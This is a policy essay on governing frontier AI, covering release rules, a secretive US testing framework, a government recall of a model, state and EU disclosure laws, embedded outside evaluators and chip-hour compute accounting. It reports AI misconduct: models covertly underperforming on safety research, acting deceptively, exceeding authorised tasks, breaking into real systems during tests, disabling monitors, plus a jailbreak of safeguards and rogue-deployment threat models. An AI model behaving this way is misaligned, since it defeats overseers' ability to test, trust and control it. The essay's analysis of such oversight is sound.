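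The current US arrangement is looser still. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group (2026). Taking part is voluntary, and the order says its framework doesn't authorise any mandatory licence. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as cybersecurity assessments. They don't cover biological weapons or loss of control, two of Amodei's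 four dangers.

Officials finished the framework in August and chose not to publish it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Only participating companies would learn the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. There is a reasonable case for hiding the test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test, but the case for hiding which companies the test applies to is weaker. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers models with state-of-the-art capabilities but doesn't clearly define the term. Critics warned that the secrecy could give some companies a head start (Nolan, 2026). Industry sources also told Semafor's *White House’s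 AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) that firms outside the briefings might not take part because they knew too little.

Several bills now before Congress would make review mandatory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in November. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare two others from early December, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act.

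| Proposal | Who tests | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order of June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Advise; the order creates no power to block |
| Anthropic's framework | Independent evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Fine the developer, halt its further launches, or restrict a model in use |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, within 30 days plus a possible 30 more | Generally hold the model back until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |
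| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that every covered model would need |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards and block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

The American AI Security Act would let a developer release its model if the government missed the deadline. That protects companies from a slow regulator, but a regulator with too few staff to meet the deadline couldn't block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made the same criticism of an earlier proposal for a mandatory CAISI evaluation. A Georgetown researcher told Gold (2026), in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, that CAISI has much less staff and computing power than the companies it tests. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google,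 Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

### Four attempts to hold a model back

In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview was too capable at cyberattacks for a public release. Gold reported that the company briefed senior officials and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic needed no law or hearing to restrict access, so it could act as soon as it decided to. It also used its own criteria to choose which banks, utilities and software companies would get a head start on fixing their systems.

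Less than three months later, Anthropic released a version for everyone, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. This version, Claude Fable 5, was the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but had much stronger safeguards. Anthropic has kept this split. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes a public Fable 5.1 and a Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Mythos is a good argument for release rules, because a training ban would keep a model from the people defending a hospital's computers as well as from the criminals who could do harm with it.

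On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to let foreign nationals, including its own employees in the United States, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic then tried the exercise on other models and found that all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government published neither its order nor its reasons, so outsiders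 had no government account to compare with Anthropic's.

Commerce relied on export law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds, a statute on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep American goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm calls the use of both novel. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and it had advised in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought the department lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

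The Commerce Department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 from the controls on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests from programmers. Fortune (2026) reported that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Another developer would probably struggle to test its own model against that standard.

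Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says the breadth of the order was unprecedented and that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some observers suspected a grudge, because earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Nobody has shown that this quarrel influenced the June order, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the order was secret and relied on a law written for another purpose. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the same standard, applied to every company, would stop nearly all new releases. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a statute with a fair and open process.

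OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress quotes a report that the administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The request seems to have had no legal force, but OpenAI complied. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says the two episodes created a licensing scheme in practice, weeks after an executive order that disclaimed one.

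In September, with no known government involvement, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a valuable launch because of a test. But OpenAI set the standard and judged the results itself, and another company with the same results could have released its model.

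These cases suggest that officials can act faster than people often assume. The Commerce Department took a model away from hundreds of millions of users in an evening. But the United States still has no statute specifying when officials may do this, what evidence they need or how a company can appeal.

### Harm before release

Supporters of a training ban object that even a well-written release rule applies too late, because the developer may test and use a model for months before any customer does.

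During that time someone could steal the model. Anthropic concedes in its own framework that a model is not safe to deploy if someone can steal or quietly copy it. A thief who has the parameters can run the model without the classifiers, however many hours testers spent on them. Amodei would require strong security and regular attempts to break into the developer's systems, which would help. But such a security rule has to apply while the company is training the model, which makes it a rule on development.

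The company can also use an unreleased model itself. One of Amodei's four dangers is that AI will automate research and so speed up the other three. If an evaluator found that a model could do this, banning its release would leave most of the risk in place, because the developer would still have the model and the chips, data and motive to automate research with it.

Testing can cause harm too. OpenAI said the breach at Hugging Face in July began during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced exploitation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The breach began with a model OpenAI had not released. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*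 (2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in any of the four cases but judged the behaviour reckless. Nolan reports that Meta also disclosed a breach in August.

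The harm in these cases did not depend on a customer using the model, and some of the bills before Congress would not cover such cases. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or stop the most powerful systems, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, so it might not have covered the breach that preceded it. The July text of another House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, and excludes access for evaluation.

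A release rule could add to the risk, because it requires more testing. Evaluators want to test models with the safeguards removed and to see how far an attack can go. Every outside organisation that receives such a model is another place from which it could leak or break out. Anthropic's framework would require evaluators to meet security standards that match their access. In October the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026).

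The objection is right about where release rules fail, but how much that matters depends on which harm one fears most. A release rule can keep a model from a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack, since that person usually has to wait for a release. It does much less to stop a model from escaping its developer's control or helping to build a more dangerous successor.

### Models that can tell a test from real use

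Release rules rely on a model behaving much the same after testing as during it. Test scenarios often contain artificial details, such as invented companies or a password left in a convenient place, and a capable model may detect them. If it does, its good behaviour shows how it acts when there are signs of a test. A model might also hold back on a test of dangerous skills and so appear harmless.

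In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), OpenAI reports a related effect in GPT-6 Astra. The company gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was presented as capabilities research, but about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed almost no gap.

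The result shows that a model's score can depend on what the model infers the task is for, and a safety regulator's tests will tend to look like safety work. It doesn't show that Astra recognised a release test or tried to cheat on one, because these were research tasks. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work but could not find the exact cause. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, who says it is also getting harder to understand why models act as they do as they grow more powerful.

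The Anthropic incidents suggest that a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may take risks it would avoid if it knew the systems were real.

When a model can recognise a test, tests of its ability probably suffer less than tests of its behaviour. An evaluator with full access can retrain a model on a task until it performs near its best, but it is much harder to create a situation that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI's tests still found enough wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra to stop its launch, so a failed test remains good evidence of danger, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety than it was when models were worse at recognising tests.

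### Models that nobody can recall

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it had never published the parameters. With an open-weight model, an order to the developer doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The download need not include the classifiers that a company runs alongside its own service, and users can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. A regulator can therefore act only before publication, and would have to assess what the model could do without its safeguards.

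Axios reported in August that the White House's testing framework excludes open models. An American rule could cover American open models, but the best open-weight models come from China. The congressman behind the American AI Security Act has a second bill that would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices, but it wouldn't stop anyone else from downloading them. The Fable 5 recall had the same weakness. One of the models that matched the demonstration in Amazon's report was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, so that skill may have remained available throughout the recall.

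Moonshot has tried to solve the problem earlier, in training. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on one hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result. The previous model had scored only 33%, so by that measure the filter cancelled about a sixth of the improvement. It may have achieved so little because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming and reasoning, which Moonshot had every reason to keep improving.

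Filtering has one real advantage, which is that every downloaded copy of a model also lacks what the model never learned. But Moonshot published the parameters on 4 November, so anyone with the right data and enough chips can now try to teach the model what the company left out. Filtering might work better for biological weapons, where the dangerous knowledge is more specialised, but Moonshot's figures don't show whether it does.

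Release rules can still give defenders time to repair their systems. If open-weight models trail the closed frontier by some months, restricting a closed model gives defenders those months before a comparable model is free to download. Restricting Mythos helped in this way. The benefit depends on defenders using the time, and it shrinks if open-weight models get closer to the frontier.

### Moving the gate inside the company

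Defenders of release rules can reply that governments could require the same tests before a company uses a model internally. The SAFE AI Act would do this by having government evaluators work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Some proposals would also require a waiting period before a new model could do AI research. Anthropic's more modest framework would have developers discuss internal models in their public risk reports when those models are substantially riskier than the ones they sell, but the reports would be required only every six months. By comparison, Anthropic went from withholding Mythos Preview to selling a public model of the same class in less than three months.

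An internal gate would close the oddest gap in Amodei's proposal, because a regulator worried about automated research could stop the developer from using the model for it. It would not prevent an accident or a theft during the tests that come before the gate. To address those risks, the government would have to set rules for how companies isolate and guard models during training.

The SAFE AI Act goes further than rules on release. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources used to develop frontier models, and require human oversight of the work. They think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency halt orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other provisions would take 18 months to come into force.

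None of these bills is law. The accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September relies largely on voluntary measures, according to the Associated Press, and Trump has objected to anything that might hold the industry back.

A gate on internal use would still let officials examine the model itself, whereas under a training ban they refuse permission on the basis of compute or a forecast, before anyone knows what the model can do. The gate should therefore produce fewer mistaken refusals. But officials would face a company that had already spent heavily on training and wanted to use the result, and every refusal would leave a dangerous model that somebody had to guard. If companies came to expect refusal, few would pay to train such a model, and the gate would then stop much of the training that a ban is meant to stop.

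## Do disclosure laws and outside auditors tell a regulator enough?

Before officials can stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, they have to learn that the model exists and what it can do. They can learn this through disclosure laws, which make companies publish documents and report incidents, and from outside researchers, whom some companies have agreed to let work inside them.

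### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) was the first American law of this kind and took effect in January 2026. Any company that trains a model above the law's compute threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they test for and address catastrophic risks, and update it every year (ZwillGen, 2025). They must also send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk.

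Those assessments cover models that a company uses internally, so SB 53 applies at a stage that most release rules don't cover. But the state's Office of Emergency Services receives the company's own summary of them, normally every three months.

A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require an actual death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows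 a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July injured nobody, so OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in to California, even though it was the year's best-known AI accident.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), is closer to California's law than the original was, but it still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules without new legislation. The office will receive the companies' safety reports, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, and Davis Polk notes that it may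 accept federal standards in place of the state's own incident reports. The amendments cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any after that (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more information. Since August 2025, anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the Act's compute threshold, so the Commission may hear about a model while it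 is still in training.

A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it send the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, and they often have to bring in independent evaluators. They must make a first report within two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, within five days if it has led to a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten for a death and within 15 for other serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category more easily than anything in SB 53, although one of the models involved had never gone on the market. Signing is voluntary, and while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, Meta refused and has to show its compliance in some other way.

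| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | The same | Developers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
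| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it | State attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | European Commission |

### Enforcement and whistleblowers

The American fines are small for companies of this size. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek them, as McGuireWoods (2025) explains, and a single fine is limited to $1 million, even for false and misleading statements. That is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large, and a smaller share for a bigger one.

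California's most prominent case against a frontier developer appears to rest on laws other than SB 53. On 16 November 2026 the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition, and quotes Bonta as calling the breach one of 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. That could cost OpenAI far more than a fine under SB 53. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

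Bonta also alleges that nobody knows the true extent of OpenAI's violations because the company has not been open or accurate about them. As a plaintiff, he has an incentive to say so, but he is also the official who enforces California's disclosure law, and ten months after it took effect he was complaining that he could not see enough. The public sees even less. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries of the incident reports, but they will be anonymous and aggregated, so they won't show which company had the accidents.

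Employees could fill some of these gaps. SB 53 requires developers to maintain an internal channel for concerns, and Steptoe notes that a whistleblower who suffers retaliation can sue. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protection. The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who comes across something alarming may have no claim. It also protects only disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, superiors or colleagues with the authority to investigate, not to journalists or outside evaluators. The EU's general whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

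### What evaluators were promised and what they got

An outside tester who has a finished model for a week can measure what it does, but can't easily find out why it does it or whether the company missed earlier warnings. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same promise on 12 September. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. AI companies also committed to independent auditors in a voluntary accord they signed at the White House that month.

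Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

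Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, a consultancy and the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic will pay for its evaluations. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a lab should do this job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out a similar principle, that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

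OpenAI has been more cautious. In its first experiment, from 21 July to 11 August, it let one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, test the system that monitors its AI agents (models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves). They found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified the fixes when Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* appeared in October. The public got a broad summary, not the 61-page report OpenAI received, and the researchers could not decide for themselves to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

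OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research has sent six people for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than an auditor.

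OpenAI argues that assessors will see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of its models, which should help them find failures the company has not anticipated (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). That is far more access than most outside testers have ever had, but well short of an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams and can choose which staff they speak to. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the same fact independently, although Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to attest.

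Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four evaluators good choices but notes that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He adds that OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face breach, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were fair, colleagues may now tell the next evaluator less, and SB 53, which protects disclosures only to certain recipients, would do little to reassure them.

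### METR's Frontier Risk Report

The best evidence of what evaluators can learn predates all of these promises. In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR study their most capable internal models and had answered questions about how they used them. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside those companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

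According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but they could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

METR reached these conclusions by looking separately at what agents could do, what they tried to do and what would stop them. On tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rewriting a program or finding software flaws, agents completed work that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. Faced with hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to have finished, but METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which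 they had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. To test the safeguards, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR still found this mostly reassuring, because monitors that could have read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost at once, and current models needed to reason in readable text to do anything that difficult.

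No regulator could have put this together from the documents that SB 53 requires, because it took a comparison across companies, private incident reports and a person trying to beat the monitors. But some of the evidence was only the companies' word, including their statements that they had not deliberately trained models to make their reasoning look legible. The absence of known power-seeking is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because agents that hid power-seeking well would leave the same record, although METR had separate grounds for thinking the agents were bad at hiding it. The report also doesn't cover developers that did not take part.

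The findings may also have become outdated within months. In its May report, METR judged that it would be very hard for current models to disable or fool monitors like Anthropic's. In October, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI's models and monitoring system were different, so METR was not necessarily wrong in May, but a regulator still relying on its report in October might have been wrong.

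### The evidence that stays private

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much difference access makes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk that AI would automate research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

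For the next review METR saw much more, including a private version of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version said the overall effect plausibly exceeded a factor of two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it made a close call sound clearer than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also thought that these models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

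METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed comes from its broader study of the same question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range for the estimate, roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

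It is reasonable to keep evaluators' evidence from competitors, and even a supporter of a training ban might agree, but keeping it from a regulator bound to secrecy is hard to justify on the same grounds. Six people at a nonprofit currently know more about how fast Anthropic is automating its research than any American disclosure law entitles an official to know. New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read the full text of a safety protocol while the public saw a redacted version, and a law could treat evaluators' reports the same way.

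### Can companies satisfy the law without changing?

Mowshowitz raised this objection in December 2026, in a reply to Amodei's latest proposals for legislation. He wants audited risk reports and says the existing ones often reveal things that embarrass the labs and alarm everybody else. But he doubts that anyone could specify a report that would be hard for a company to game. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps its own safety policy alongside it. He has the same worry about testing and auditing, since the major labs already test their models and an audit with no consequences would add little. He also thinks the companies have retreated from full employee-like access because openness proved expensive and put their intellectual property at risk.

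The two frameworks may reflect legal caution rather than bad faith. SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework, so the company's lawyers have good reason to promise only what it is sure to do. But this still supports Mowshowitz's argument, because a law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum standard gives companies a reason to promise little.

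The best answer is in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment. Like Winter and Bullock, Ziosi and colleagues worry about rules written too early, but they also think the damage may come first if governments wait for certainty. Disclosure gives governments evidence while they decide, and it creates demand for people who can check that evidence. On this view it matters less that some reports are evasive, because officials can still use an evasive report to work out what to ask next. Ziosi and colleagues don't think the law is sufficient, and they want California to get fuller information about serious incidents, strengthen outside evaluation and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

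Events since the summer give their argument some support. Bonta's lawsuit relies partly on what OpenAI had published, including the October finding about disabled monitors. California has also adopted two laws that create a framework for independent audits and a state registry of auditors, with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that on 18 November the state went beyond disclosure and recommended safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. These are only recommendations, but they came less than 11 months after SB 53 took effect.

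The lawsuit also gives companies a reason to volunteer less information in future. If companies can be sued over what they disclose but face no penalty for staying silent, the most open company suffers most. Governments that want the information will therefore have to require it and set penalties high enough to deter omissions.

### Auditors who need an invitation

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have supplied access and free use of their models. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it can't buy the access it needs from companies. A company can decline to renew an evaluator's access without giving a reason, and an evaluator who knows this may soften a finding.

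METR's experience with Anthropic is some evidence against that suspicion. METR published its criticism of Anthropic's February report in May, and by October Anthropic had given it more access than before. But Anthropic wants a reputation for openness, and a company that didn't want one could choose a gentler reviewer or none.

Even a company that willingly admits outside investigators may give them too little time. Mother Jones reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face breach spent six days on site in total and had to leave much of its analysis to AI agents, whose judgement it considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. There are also few qualified people. Since working on the Carnegie study, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.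 Such moves spread expertise, but they make it harder to find auditors who have never worked for an AI company or a regulator and don't hope to.

A legal right of entry would solve more of these problems than greater voluntary cooperation from the companies. Regulators could then choose the evaluators, set the scope of the evaluations and read the unredacted findings. Evaluators would still need strong security. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys this year, though it only gave access to public models.

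None of this would by itself let a regulator stop anything. METR didn't publish its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold until 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. If Anthropic's models really were improving at twice the old rate, they would have made about eight months' worth of progress at the old rate in that time. SB 53 didn't require Anthropic to slow down or ask permission in response to the finding. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model in Europe, but it can't stop an American company from using the same model to do research in San Francisco.

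## Can large AI computations be monitored?

Disclosure laws and embedded evaluators depend on what a company writes down or agrees to show. Compute monitoring could give officials evidence of their own, which they currently have very little of. The compute thresholds in European and American rules have relied on totals that developers report. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical way to check those totals.

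With such a check, a regulator could find out whether a developer had failed to report a large training run. The regulator still couldn't tell whether the resulting model was dangerous, and people disagree about whether compute is the right thing to measure.

### Why watch chips rather than code?

A trained model and the code that trained it are files, so anyone who has them can copy them for almost nothing and send them abroad in an afternoon. Chips are much harder to hide. At the 2025 price in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, 10,000 Nvidia H100s would cost about $310 million, not including a building, cooling and a power connection.

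Ansari counts fewer than two dozen factories that could make even reasonably advanced chips in 2023. A government could start to estimate how many AI chips exist by counting those that leave these factories. Counting gets harder once the chips have passed through several resellers, and millions had been sold before anyone proposed a register.

### Counting chip-hours

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a data centre has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A good AI chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so assume that it achieves 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand chips then perform

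10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second.

Dividing 10^26 by that rate gives 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. A hundred thousand chips would need about 29 days.

Either way, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how an inspector could use this figure, in a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have been doing, and the inspector checks the entries. The operator then has to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a prohibited run.

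The larger the site, the greater the share of its chip-hours an inspector has to confirm to rule out a prohibited run. A site with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours a year, so an inspector who has confirmed just over a fifth of them can rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP that year. At a site with 100,000 chips, the same run would use only 8% of the hours, so the inspector would have to confirm more than 92%. Scher and colleagues would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and the larger site could finish a run of that size in about seven hours. No register of hours is accurate enough to catch that, so the inspector would need to know what the chips were computing.

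The 40% utilisation figure is also a guess. If the operator managed 50%, the smaller site would finish in 231 days instead of 289. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating a site's best possible utilisation among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### The tools

The table uses Ansari's ratings from April 2026. "Near-term" means a tool needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Needs research" means a tool looks technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari didn't rate network taps separately, so their row gives the rating for software that recognises AI training from a data centre's power use and traffic.

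| Tool | What it records | Who sees it | What it can show | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and registries | Each chip's identity, buyer and later transfers | Sellers and the government | Who last held the chip lawfully | Near-term |
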